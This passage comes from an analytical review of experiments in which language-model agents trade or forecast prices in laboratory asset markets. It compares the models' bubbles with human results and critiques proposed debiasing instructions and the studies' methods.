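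Some of this difference comes from the method. An agent can hardly write about reselling an overpriced share when the share isn't overpriced, so the score for knowing speculation would rise with the price even if the agents' attitudes never changed. The judging model also received the price, the fundamental value and recent returns, so a high price could have led it to score an ambiguous plan as speculative. Hiding the price from the judge would have been a useful check. The threshold is also very low, since a price of 15 counts as a bubble.

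The researchers checked whether the agents' written plans predicted their behaviour. They counted words related to buying and selling in each plan and classed it as a buy, a sell or neither. With each step up the scale from sell to neither to buy, an agent was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period. The plans therefore help predict what agents will do, but this check doesn't show that the judge identified the agents' reasons correctly, or that the reasons they wrote down produced their orders.

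The herding result is the least surprising, because these agents, like the traders in the 1988 market, have no private information to ignore. The experiment therefore doesn't test how they would treat a private signal that conflicted with the crowd.

### Instructions that enlarge or shrink the bubble

Ouyang and Sui tested causes more directly by changing the agents' instructions. For each of the twenty mechanisms, they wrote one instruction that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and gave every agent in a market the same instruction. For example, they encouraged momentum by telling agents to chase price trends and disregard fundamentals, and discouraged it by telling them to give less weight to recent trends and more to the constant fundamental value.

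The results are almost certainly average market prices, and the table below treats them that way, although the researchers describe them as changes in reasoning scores, such as a rise of 5.32 in momentum. Those scores can't exceed 1, but the results range from 14 to 23. All twenty mechanisms also have the same benchmark, 16.96, which would be an extraordinary coincidence for twenty different scores but makes sense as the average price in markets without any added instruction. In addition, a higher extrapolation score means that an agent relies more on fundamental value, yet the researchers describe a fall of 2.23 as a return to fundamentals, which makes sense only if the number is a price.

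| Mechanism | Price when encouraged | Price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| "This time is different" thinking | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Knowing speculation | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Buying because the price has risen | 20.59 | 15.39 |
| Extrapolation | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Herding | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Without any added instruction, the share traded 2.96 above its value on average. Encouraging momentum almost tripled this overpricing, to 8.28, while discouraging momentum halved it, to 1.44. Discouraging extrapolation removed three-quarters of the original overpricing. Neither herding instruction made a statistically significant difference.

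The instructions that discourage a mechanism are a better test of what drove the benchmark bubble than those that encourage one, because removing a cause should shrink its effect. If an agent chases trends after being told to, that mainly shows that it follows instructions.

Even these results don't single out particular causes very well. "This time is different" thinking was hardly more common when prices were high, yet discouraging it lowered the average price by about 2, more than discouraging momentum did. The average price was below the benchmark for all twenty discouraging instructions, although the difference was statistically significant for only about half of them. Ouyang and Sui designed these instructions to direct attention towards fundamentals, statistical discipline and risk control as well as away from the targeted habit, so perhaps almost any reminder of that kind lowers prices.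 Prices in the benchmark markets may also have been a little high by chance, which would make every instruction look helpful, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest effects.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, is the most interesting exception. Economists usually class it as a bias, but encouraging it brought the average price down to 14.09, closer to fundamental value than under any instruction that discouraged a bias. Encouraging the disposition effect also seems to have lowered the price, though the evidence is weaker. A human bias can therefore stabilise a market, and reducing agents' biases one at a time won't necessarily make their prices more accurate.

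### Should regulators require such instructions?

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require debiasing instructions, which they call "cognitive guardrails", in commercial trading agents. Adding a paragraph to an agent's instructions takes almost no effort and takes effect before a bubble starts, whereas nobody can edit the habits of human traders. In their experiment, a few sentences removed between half and three-quarters of the overpricing.

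The experiment made this easier than it would be in a real market. The agents knew that the share was worth exactly 14, so an instruction to focus on fundamental value directed them to the right price. An agent trading ordinary shares would have to estimate their value. If many agents made their estimates with the same model, a regulation requiring them all to trust those estimates could correlate their trades and hold a price at the wrong level.

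Another difficulty is that firms may not comply. Every agent in a market received the same instruction, so the experiment can't show what happens if some firms leave it out. They might well want to, because a trader who buys early in a bubble and sells before the crash makes money. A firm could also include the required text and add instructions that undo it. This would probably be a serious problem, since encouraging momentum raised the average price by 5.3 and discouraging it lowered the price by only 1.5.

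Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that their markets contained no human traders, and that a general instruction may have less effect on the many commercial trading systems whose models companies have trained further for the task. The proposal best fits advisory tools and agents built on ordinary chat models. It would be reasonable to require firms to test their instructions for these systems in simulated markets. Requiring specific wording seems premature when the evidence comes from one market with a known, constant value.

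One alternative researchers have considered to changing the instructions is using a larger model. Ouyang and Sui cite *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), in which Bini, Cong and colleagues found fewer biases in larger models. GPT-4o priced the share better than GPT-4o mini, but there was also a gap between the two Llama models, which both have 70 billion parameters, so size is far from the whole explanation.

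The other is to have the model reason for longer before it answers. *AI Bubbles with Large Language Models* (Cartea, Drouard and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a sequential bubble game, in which traders are usually offered an overpriced asset one after another and each must decide whether a later trader will pay even more. According to Ouyang and Sui, more reasoning effort reduced speculative buying but did not eliminate it. This makes sense if some of the buying is deliberate, because an agent that believes a later trader will overpay may still choose to buy after thinking longer. More encouragingly, *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues in which recent reasoning models traded on fundamental value.

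### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave different results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an MSE of 0.54 in the Caltech markets and 18.5 in the later markets, while GPT-4o had an MSE of 0.79 in the first and 27.6 in the second. Ouyang and Sui describe their results as complementing the Caltech findings, but they don't explain why the same two models produced such different prices.

A small part of the gap may come from the arithmetic, if Henning and colleagues averaged the three markets before measuring mispricing, as they did for people. Calculated over individual prices, the MSE for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be

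(14.65 − 14)² + 1.00² ≈ 1.4

The same calculation gives about 1.6 for GPT-4o. But an MSE of 1.4 is still a long way from 18.5.

The conflict could also be due to chance, since the Caltech group ran only three markets per model. The later study appears to have been much larger. Its analysis of excess bids covers 3,211 price changes, as many as 169 markets of 20 periods would produce, although that total includes markets with two models. But to explain the conflict, chance would need to have affected the results for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

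The published instructions and rules differ in several ways that could matter more.

| Feature | Caltech | Ouyang and Sui | Likely effect on bubbles in the later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of periods | 30 | 20 | Smaller |
| Agent's role | "a subject" in an experiment | "rational, profit-maximizing participant" | Smaller |
| Fundamental value | Agents learn only the redemption payment of 14 | Agents learn that the value is exactly 14 at all times | Smaller |
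| Review after practice | Open-ended | Agents consider whether they bought above fundamental value | Smaller |
| Warning about paying more than 14 late in the market | Given twice | None | Larger |
| Redemption payment in each round's update | Shown | Not shown | Larger |
| Permitted order prices | Within 20 percent of the last price | Any positive whole number | Larger |
| Price history | File of past rounds | Last three periods | Larger |

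The conflict is more puzzling because the later agents had better information about the share's value. Their instructions gave both the formula and the answer, so they didn't have to divide 0.7 by 0.05 themselves. If knowing the value were enough to prevent a bubble, these markets should have been calmer than the earlier ones.

The warning seems the most promising of the differences that could have made bubbles larger. The Caltech instructions stated twice that an agent that paid more than 14 near the end might have to redeem the share for 14. This is exactly the loss a speculator risks, whereas an agent told only that the share is worth 14 could still expect someone else to pay 17. Making agents more loss-averse almost eliminated the overpricing, which fits this explanation.

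The short price history might also matter. An agent that sees only 16, 17 and 18 sees a rising price but not the earlier periods when the share traded at 14. The limit on order prices is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o. At Caltech, the price in GPT-4o's market was usually 15, and the limit would have let agents bid up to 18, so something else kept their bids down. The limit could still have helped in the first few rounds by preventing an extreme opening price.

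Researchers haven't tested these differences one at a time in this market. Saxena and colleagues did vary two other settings in a market where a formula calculates the price from agents' forecasts. They changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and how many of its own past answers an agent could see. Their main results held with both changes, so these settings are less likely to explain the difference here, though this market might respond differently. Companies also update commercial models without changing their names, so the two groups may not have used the same version of GPT-4o.

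Ouyang and Sui mention an answer field called "observations_and_thoughts" and upper limits on forecasts, but neither appears in the instructions they published. The published instructions may therefore be a tidied summary of what the agents received. If so, some of the differences in the table may not be real.

The experiments with added instructions at least show that wording can move prices by roughly as much as GPT-4o's results differ between the two studies. GPT-4o's typical gap from 14 was 5.3 in the later study and about 1.3 at Caltech, calculated over individual prices. Across all the models in the later study, an instruction to follow momentum moved the average price by 5.3. A cheap, direct test would be to run GPT-4o with both sets of instructions under the same trading rules, then add or remove the warning, the price limit and the longer price history one by one.

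## Markets moved by forecasts: fifteen models compared with people

In the Caltech markets and in Ouyang and Sui's, agents both forecast the price and traded the share, but their orders did not always follow from their forecasts. In an older kind of laboratory market, participants only forecast, and a computer buys and sells on the assumption that they believe their forecasts. Of the fifteen models researchers have tested in this kind of market, four produced a bubble every time, and three of those four overpriced the asset by more than people did.

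### Six forecasters and one equation

Cars Hommes, Joep Sonnemans and two colleagues ran the version that later studies copy, and described it in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). Each of six participants advised a pension fund that divided its money between a bank account paying 5 percent a period and a stock paying an average dividend of 3 guilders. The participants knew both figures, so they could have worked out the fundamental value, 3 / 0.05 = 60. They also knew that a higher forecast would lead their fund to buy more stock. They did not know how many other advisers there were, what the others forecast, or how the computer set the price. It used this equation for 50 periods:

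p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2018), in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, derive the price equation from a simple model of the funds. Each fund's demand is proportional to the gain it expects from holding a share instead of keeping the money in the bank. This gain is the forecast price plus the dividend, minus 1.05 times the current price. The net supply of stock is zero, so the optimistic funds must buy exactly what the pessimistic funds sell short. That happens only when the average expected gain is zero, and solving for the current price gives the equation.

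If all six participants forecast 90, the price is (90 + 3) / 1.05 = 88.6. The price's distance from 60 is always the average forecast's distance from 60 divided by 1.05, so nearly 5 percent of any overestimate disappears. This is because, as at Caltech, the dividend on an overpriced share is too low to justify holding it unless the price rises. A bubble therefore needs forecasts that keep rising fast enough to more than offset this pull towards 60. But the pull is weak, and if everyone forecast the last price, an overpricing would take about 14 periods to halve.

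The payments did little to strengthen it, because they rewarded participants for agreeing with each other, whether or not they agreed on the right value. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and earnings fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. Six participants who all forecast 90 in every period would miss by only 1.4 and each earn 1,246 points per period, or 96 percent of the maximum. If one of them switched to 60, the price would fall only to 83.8 and that participant would earn nothing.

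Overpricing also costs participants less here than at Caltech. They do not own the stock, so they can't lose money by paying too much for it, and no final redemption payment brings the price back down. The computer rejects any forecast above 1,000, which participants discover only by trying one. This is the only firm limit, and it keeps the price from going above 1,003 / 1.05, or about 955.

### How fast a bubble has to grow

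Under rational expectations, forecasts are unbiased and consistent with how prices form. A price of 60 fits this condition, but so does a price of 60 + c × 1.05ᵗ, where t is the period and c is any positive constant. On such a path, called a rational bubble, the gap between the price and 60 grows by 5 percent a period, everyone's forecast is right, and the rising price exactly makes up for the low dividend. Once forecasters learn that the price can't rise above 1,000, the only rational forecast is 60.

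A rational bubble that started at a price of 90 would need about 70 periods to reach 955, but the experiment lasts only 50. Researchers call a bubble that grows faster than this speculative and usually attribute it to trend extrapolation.

Extrapolation has an unusually strong effect here because of when participants make their forecasts. They forecast the next period's price before seeing the current one, so they are looking two periods beyond the last price they know. Someone who extends the recent trend in a straight line therefore adds the latest price change twice. The table below applies the equation to six forecasters after the price has risen from 60 to 63, first when all six add the latest change once and then when all six add it twice.

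| Period | Price if all add the change once | Price if all add it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 63 | 63 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 68.6 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 71.1 | 130.9 |
| 7 | 71.8 | 191.4 |
| 8 | 71.9 | 300.4 |
| 9 | 71.4 | 496.6 |
| 10 | 70.4 | 849.5 |

When forecasters add the latest price change once, the price rises to 72 and then returns to 60 in slowly shrinking swings, but when they add it twice, the price is close to its ceiling by period 10. The threshold is 1.05 times the latest change, so a modest difference in how strongly forecasters extrapolate can turn a calm market into an enormous bubble.

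### How often people produce a bubble

Very large bubbles appeared in five of the six human markets in 2008. *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* attributes them to trend chasing. Participants in the same market tended to settle on a common strategy even though they could not see each other's forecasts.

Five out of six markets is 83 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 percent to almost 100. In the 2018 experiment, Hommes and colleagues found that five of thirteen six-person markets were stable, and some of the others peaked at only three or four times the fundamental value. They suggest that the results may have been calmer because of a new message saying that experts considered the market overvalued, which participants had a one-in-four chance of seeing when the price was far too high.

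Six more markets had 92 to 104 people each. Some of these bubbled too, although no individual had much influence on the price, so a bubble doesn't depend on one person's wild guess. A single wild guess could conceivably start a trend in the small markets, where each forecast has a weight of one-sixth.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when trends help and when they don't

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put language models into a gentler version of this market. They followed a human experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues (2009) that compared two kinds of feedback. In a positive feedback market, higher forecasts raise the price, as they do for stocks. In a negative feedback market, higher forecasts lower it, as when farmers who expect a good price plant more and flood the market. The equation for negative feedback is

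p = (123 − average forecast) / 1.05

plus a little random noise, which the researchers also added to the positive version. Both markets settle at 60 if everyone forecasts 60. But if everyone forecasts 90, the price is 88.6 with positive feedback and 31.4 with negative feedback. A shared mistake nearly confirms itself in one market and costs everyone their earnings in the other.

With negative feedback, prices in the human markets usually reached 60 within about ten periods. Prices took 10 to 15 periods to reach it with GPT-4 agents and about 25 with GPT-3.5 agents. With positive feedback, prices in the human markets swung widely and often failed to settle. GPT-3.5 agents produced large, slow price swings, while prices with GPT-4 agents soon settled slightly above 60.

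The researchers measured trend-following by estimating what fraction of the latest price change each participant added to the forecast. On average, people added 0.67 of the change with positive feedback and zero with negative feedback. GPT-4 came close to both figures, and GPT-3.5 extrapolated more than people did with positive feedback. So the models adjusted to the kind of market they were in, although their instructions had told them which kind it was.

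These markets could not easily have produced a bubble on the scale of 2008. Participants forecast only one period ahead, so extending the trend in a straight line adds only 1 times the latest change, below the dividing line of 1.05. GPT-4's calm prices are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in the original market.

Memory mattered more than temperature. The agents always saw the full history of prices and their own forecasts. The memory setting controlled how many of their previous answers, including their reasoning, they also saw. GPT-4 failed to settle in either kind of market when it saw only one previous answer, but settled when it saw three or five. Later models may be less sensitive, since Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in 56 of 58 runs across all the memory and temperature settings that Saxena and colleagues tried.

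The agents' strategies were more tightly clustered than people's. With positive feedback, the human participants formed two groups: some started from the last price and added the trend, while others gradually adjusted their own previous forecasts. None of the models produced a distinct group that started from the last price. These results came from the highest temperature tested, so random variation in the models' answers did not make up for the missing variety.

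The randomness could still reverse a price trend. In one GPT-3.5 run, the price had been climbing for a long time when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, giving as its reason that it expected the upward trend to continue. With six forecasters, a cut of 2.5 lowers the price by only about 0.4, but another agent had already slowed the rise, so the cut was enough to stop it. The other agents kept writing about an upward trend for a few periods while their forecasts began to fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the agents' explanations and forecasts to noise. It is also a reason for caution about the notes that Ouyang and Sui used as evidence of motives.

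### Fifteen models in the original market

In April 2026, Saxena and colleagues reported rerunning the 2008 market with six copies of one model in place of six people. The agents received almost the same instructions as the human participants, plus a request to give their reasoning before each forecast. They saw the full price history and their last two answers.

The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. This threshold is high, since the equivalent price at Caltech would be 70, more than twice the human average there. Lower and higher thresholds gave almost the same classification, because prices in most markets either rose far above 60 or stayed fairly close to it.

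In the table below, the average price comes from the relative deviation the researchers report. The last two columns cover only runs with a bubble, and show how many periods the price took to peak and then to fall to half its peak.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Periods to peak | Periods to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 100% | 430 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
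| OLMO-Think (Ai2) | 17 | 100% | 425 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 | 100% | 255 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 15 | 40% | 187 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 | 100% | 145 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0% | 76 | | |
| OLMO-Instruct (Ai2) | 20 | 0% | 68 | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 20 | 0% | 65 | | |
| R1-Qwen (DeepSeek) | 17 | 0% | 65 | | |
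| R1-Llama (DeepSeek) | 19 | 0% | 61 | | |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0% | 61 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 6 | 0% | 60 | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 6 | 0% | 60 | | |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 6 | 0% | 60 | | |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 18 | 0% | 58 | | |

Of the ten models without bubbles, Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout every run, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or very near 60, and the other seven drifted or fluctuated. Saxena and colleagues tested whether each agent's forecasts were systematically off, and at least 79 percent of the agents in each of these seven models failed. The test does not show whether the errors matter, because small, regular errors in a calm market are easier to detect than large errors in a volatile one. Most of GPT-4.1's agents failed even though its price averaged 60, while only 22 percent of o3's agents failed despite a bubble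 in every run.

Except for Qwen3-32B, the bubble-prone models reached the peak about twice as fast as people did. They took six to eight periods, which is roughly what the equation produces when everyone continues the trend in a straight line, or slightly faster. People must have extrapolated more cautiously, disagreed more, or taken longer to join in.

The biggest bubbles stopped at a hidden limit, so their height is weak evidence about the models. OLMO-Think's peaks averaged about 954, so practically every run reached the ceiling of 955. At that point every forecast is 1,000, which is at least 45 too high, so the trend ends and everyone stops earning. Without the limit, nothing in the equation would have stopped the bubbles at that height.

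The pattern reversed when prices fell. With human forecasters, the price halved in about three periods, while with o3-mini it took almost 14. If forecasters at the ceiling had just repeated the last price, the weak pull towards 60 would have halved the price in about 16 periods. The o3-mini agents therefore seem to have stopped extrapolating the rise but been slow to extrapolate the fall, whereas people seem to have extrapolated the crash as readily as the boom.

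Saxena and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-14B represents people better than rational expectations do. It matches the human markets fairly well on how often bubbles occur and how large the overpricing is, but not on the shape of the bubbles. However, the comparison is too favorable to the model, because a rational bubble was never likely to describe what people do. It needs a very high starting price to grow so large in the time available. The two rational bubbles in their results start at about 480 and 660, while the instructions had suggested an opening price between 0 and 100.

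### Are middling models the most prone to bubbles?

The researchers propose that, to produce bubbles, a model must be capable enough to extrapolate a curve but not so capable that it works out the fundamental value and sticks to it. It must also tend to make aggressive forecasts. They measured capability by averaging scores on three tests: Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and SciCode (scientific programming). To measure aggressiveness, they showed every model the same gently accelerating prices, ending at 63.49 and 67.47, and asked for a forecast two periods ahead. A straight line gives 75.4, so any higher forecast implies that the rise will accelerate.

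Low scorers generally made biased forecasts without producing bubbles, high scorers generally forecast 60, and the bubbles came from aggressive models with scores in between. This pattern is plausible, but fifteen models are a small sample for a theory in which bubbles depend on two variables and peak at middling scores.

The best evidence for the rising side of the hump comes from a single model, Qwen3-14B, which has a switch for reasoning (writing out its working before it answers). With reasoning on, it produced a bubble of some kind in all 20 runs and a speculative bubble in almost all of them. With only that setting changed, it produced none in 40 runs, so reasoning caused the bubbles, at least for this model. Without reasoning, 90 percent of the agents still made biased forecasts, but they didn't extrapolate strongly enough to produce a bubble.

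In a second experiment, agents with reasoning off were told to model "second and higher order trends", and they produced bubbles in 52 percent of 40 runs. Saxena and colleagues treat this as evidence about non-linear extrapolation but note that the instruction may have had other effects. It almost certainly did, since it also told agents to think step by step and to extend trends into the future. In theory, the straight-line rule in the earlier table can produce a bubble without any non-linear extrapolation. Describing non-linear methods doesn't guarantee a bubble either, since GPT-4.1 agents often did so but then toned down their forecasts, and the price stayed around 60.

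Reasoning may distinguish the models that produced bubbles better than middling capability does. All five are reasoning models. Ai2's two models both have seven billion parameters, but OLMO-Think, which reasons at length, produced bubbles in all 17 runs, while OLMO-Instruct produced them in none of 20. Reasoning is not sufficient, though, since DeepSeek's two small reasoning models, GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models never produced bubbles.

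There is less evidence for the falling side of the hump, because nobody has made a bubble-prone model more capable while keeping everything else the same. The closest comparison is between Qwen3-14B, which had a bubble rate of 100 percent, and the larger Qwen3-32B, which had a rate of 40 percent. Some of the larger model's runs settled on 60, as one would expect of a model near the upper edge of the bubble-prone range.

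OpenAI's o3 produced a bubble in every run, even though Saxena and colleagues count it among the frontier or near-frontier models. They note that its bubbles burst quickly and that only one of the six was speculative by their test, which checks whether the price's gap from 60 grew significantly faster than 5 percent a period. But the other five can't have been rational bubbles in any ordinary sense. At 5 percent a period, a gap grows by only about half in eight periods, so a price that peaked near 800 would have had to start above 500. More likely, the rises were too short or too uneven for the test to detect their speed. Capability may have shortened o3's bubbles without preventing them, since its average overpricing was much lower than o3-mini's.

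Other experiments fit the hump only loosely. Saxena and colleagues cite Muntoni (2025), who found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people but did not have rational expectations either. Those models could be one end of the hump, and the recent reasoning models that stuck to fundamental value in Wang and colleagues' work could be the other, but there are no results from models in the middle to confirm this. GPT-3.5 fits the theory poorly, because it was the weakest of the models tested with positive feedback yet produced wider swings than GPT-4.

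The ranking also changes with the market. GPT-4o mini had the second-worst mispricing of the fourteen models in Ouyang and Sui's experiment, where its prices were typically off by almost three-quarters of the share's value. In the forecasting market, its prices were 26 percent too high on average and never formed a bubble. A model that resists bubbles when it forecasts may not resist them when it trades, so regulators are unlikely to be able to identify safe models from a capability score alone.

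### Models that recognise the experiment

The 2008 experiment is well known, so a model trained on accounts of it might be recalling it instead of forecasting. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by searching the agents' reasoning for telltale words such as "Hommes" and "laboratory". They also gave each model the instructions and asked it, five times per question, to name the experiment and give its main result and the approximate height of the bubbles.

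o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the experiment and its main finding. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the main finding but not the source. The other ten models showed no sign of recognizing the experiment. No model gave an accurate figure for how high the bubbles went. Their guesses for the peak were generally between 100 and 300, but the real peak was close to 1,000.

The researchers conclude that models recognizing the experiment does not drive the main results, because no model reproduced the human prices. This is convincing for the bubbles, since Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, OLMO-Think and o3-mini all produced them without any sign of knowing the experiment.

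The calm results are harder to interpret because all three models that stayed at or near 60 recognised at least the main finding. Having read about the experiment could help a model avoid the bubble, since any description is likely to include the fundamental value and perhaps a warning about people who ignored it. In one of the mixed markets, Gemini 3 Flash referred to the price equation, which was not in its instructions. The most capable models are also the most likely to have learned the literature, so the falling side of the hump could reflect better reasoning, better memory or both.

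Recognition might even encourage a bubble. o3 used the word "laboratory" in 311 of its 1,800 explanations, usually when working out how to maximise its earnings. An agent that believes it is in a laboratory market known for bubbles has good reason to forecast a rising price, and if all six copies do so, they will be right for a while. Saxena and colleagues found no sign that o3 was deliberately imitating people, so this is only a possible explanation for its unusual results.

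Changing the market's dividend and interest rate, and replacing the pension funds with an unfamiliar story, would help separate memory from reasoning. If forecasts from the Gemini models and GPT-5 Mini still went straight to the new fundamental value, their stability would be much more reassuring.

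## Mixed markets: when different models meet

When Saxena and colleagues filled the forecasting market with six copies of one model, the result was nearly always the same from run to run. Of the fifteen models they tested, only Qwen3-32B produced a bubble in some runs and not in others. That consistency disappeared when they put six different models in one market. The models changed their forecasts in response to each other, so how each one behaved among its own copies was no longer enough to predict the price.

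### Six different models in one market

Of the six models, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always produced bubbles on their own. R1-Llama and Gemma 3 27B had made biased forecasts without producing bubbles, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or very near the fundamental value of 60. The researchers ran this market 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, changing only the random seed, and 37 more times at lower temperatures.

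In the table below, a half of the experiment (25 periods) has large swings if the standard deviation of its prices is above 100.

| Outcome | Temperature 1.0 (50 runs) | 0.7 (17 runs) | 0.3 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, large swings in the first half only | 30% | 12% | 45% |
| Bubble, large swings in the second half only | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Bubble, large swings in both halves | 10% | 29% | 10% |
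| No bubble, some swings | 18% | 24% | 25% |
| No bubble, steady prices | 30% | 35% | 20% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 main runs (52 percent). With this many runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 66 percent, but the market clearly had no single typical outcome.

In six runs, the price was relatively calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed, without any news or outside shock. All six were at the highest temperature. If temperature made no difference, that would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so late bubbles may well need some extra randomness, such as an odd forecast that starts a trend. Even the calm periods could be volatile, since a standard deviation just under 100 allows large swings around a value of 60.

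The height of the bubbles proves that the steadiest models did not keep forecasting 60. No forecast can exceed 1,000. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had both forecast 60 while the other four models forecast 1,000, the average forecast would have been 4,120 / 6 = 686.7, and the price would have been

(686.7 + 3) / 1.05 ≈ 657

The paper puts this limit at 654.5, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the argument. Prices went well above both figures, so at least one of the two models must have raised its forecast. Only a price above 806 would prove that both models had, because 806 is the limit with one forecast of 60 and five of 1,000.

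Other models probably had to join in long before the price got that high. Suppose n of the six forecasters add a multiple of the latest price change to the last price, while the rest always forecast 60. Under the price equation, swings then grow only if the multiple is above 1.05 × 6/n.

| Forecasters who extrapolate | Multiple needed for growing swings |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.58 |
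| 3 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 3.15 |

A forecaster who extends the trend in a straight line adds the latest change twice, so after a rise from 60 to 63 the forecast is 69. Three such forecasters are not quite enough to destabilise the market, but four are. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think could have destabilised it by themselves only by extrapolating much more steeply, forecasting more than 72 after the same rise.

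Even one forecaster that doesn't follow the trend makes the first peak much lower. If five forecasters extend a rise from 60 to 63 in a straight line and the sixth always forecasts 60, the first peak is 86.5, compared with almost 850 when all six follow the trend. However, the swings after that peak get wider.

The models could not see each other's forecasts, but they could coordinate on the price. Saxena and colleagues divided the agents' squared forecast errors into a part due to disagreement among the agents and a part due to the error of their average forecast. The error of the average forecast accounted for 41 percent of the total, so much of the agents' error was shared even though they ran on six different models.

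### Five copies of Qwen3-14B and one newcomer

The researchers put a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents to see how a steady model adapts. Both models first forecast 60, then switched to following the trend. A bubble formed in every run.

| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwen3-14B agents | Periods to peak | Periods to halve |
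|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | | | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points. Gemini 3 Flash earned 41 percent of the points it would have earned by forecasting perfectly in every period, and GPT-5 Mini earned 25 percent.

Their written explanations suggest a reason for the difference. GPT-5 Mini's explanations shifted gradually from fundamental value to a mix of value and trend, and then to extrapolation alone. Because of this caution, it earned less than the Qwen3-14B agents around it. In its explanations, Gemini 3 Flash soon began estimating what the other participants would forecast and basing its own forecast on the price that would result.

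Gemini 3 Flash also knew the price equation, so it could calculate the price if it correctly guessed the other agents' average forecast. Its higher earnings could therefore reflect knowledge of this particular experiment as well as skill at predicting other agents.

The experiment gave each agent points for the accuracy of its own forecasts, and no points passed from one agent to another. Saxena and colleagues therefore overstate what happened when they describe Gemini 3 Flash as exploiting the Qwen3-14B agents and compare its strategy to that of an "apex predator". The Qwen3-14B agents earned about 4 percent less alongside Gemini 3 Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini, but this may be because sharper bubbles are harder for everyone to forecast.

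The researchers conclude that Gemini 3 Flash made the market more volatile and GPT-5 Mini made it less so. With Gemini 3 Flash, the price peaked half a period sooner than in the all-Qwen market, but it halved almost three periods sooner. With GPT-5 Mini, the rise took 2.6 periods longer and the fall took about the same time. A faster crash is worse for anyone who has just bought the asset, but it also ends the mispricing earlier, so Gemini 3 Flash may not have done more harm overall.

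### Why sensible forecasters abandon the right value

Economists describe this behaviour with heuristic switching models, in which agents choose among a few simple forecasting rules and move towards whichever has performed best recently. Saxena and colleagues cite versions by Brock and Hommes (1998) and by Anufriev and Hommes (2012), both written to explain markets without AI. People also switch rules in laboratory experiments. In one that Hommes and colleagues published in 2005, a participant forecast the fundamental value for four periods before starting to follow the trend.

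An agent can either always forecast 60, the correct value, or extend the trend. Forecasting 60 earns 1,300 points when the price is 60 and 1,061 when it is 63, but nothing once it reaches 67. An agent that wants to maximise its earnings should therefore switch to extending the trend after a fairly small rise in price.

But each switch makes the market less stable. When the number of trend-followers goes from three to four, the multiple needed for growing swings falls from 2.10 to 1.58, and straight-line extrapolation becomes enough to produce them. Prices then move further from 60, which gives the holdouts more reason to switch. This can happen even if every agent judges its own interests correctly, because agents are not rewarded or penalized for how their forecasts affect the market's stability.

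This could also explain why the 50 runs split so evenly. If early prices stay close to 60, the steady models keep earning and gain nothing by changing. If a few high forecasts push the price past 67, the steady models start to abandon their forecasts of 60, which were holding the price down. The process can reverse after a crash, when trend-followers make very large errors and forecasting 60 becomes attractive again. The researchers did not test this explanation, but could do so by checking whether prices in the first few periods predict which runs produce a bubble.

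The switch complicates the earlier finding that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini behave much as rational expectations predict. Forecasting 60 is rational when everyone else forecasts 60, but with five trend-followers in the market, the rational forecast is the price their forecasts will produce. An agent that predicted that price perfectly would earn close to 1,300 points per period, and neither newcomer earned half of that.

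### Mixed markets in which the agents trade

A steady agent that can trade doesn't have to predict the price correctly to come out ahead. If the price is 20 and the share is worth 14, the agent can sell its shares, collect interest on the cash and ignore the boom. But once it has sold everything, it no longer influences the price, whereas a forecast of 60 in the forecasting market counts for one-sixth of the average in every period.

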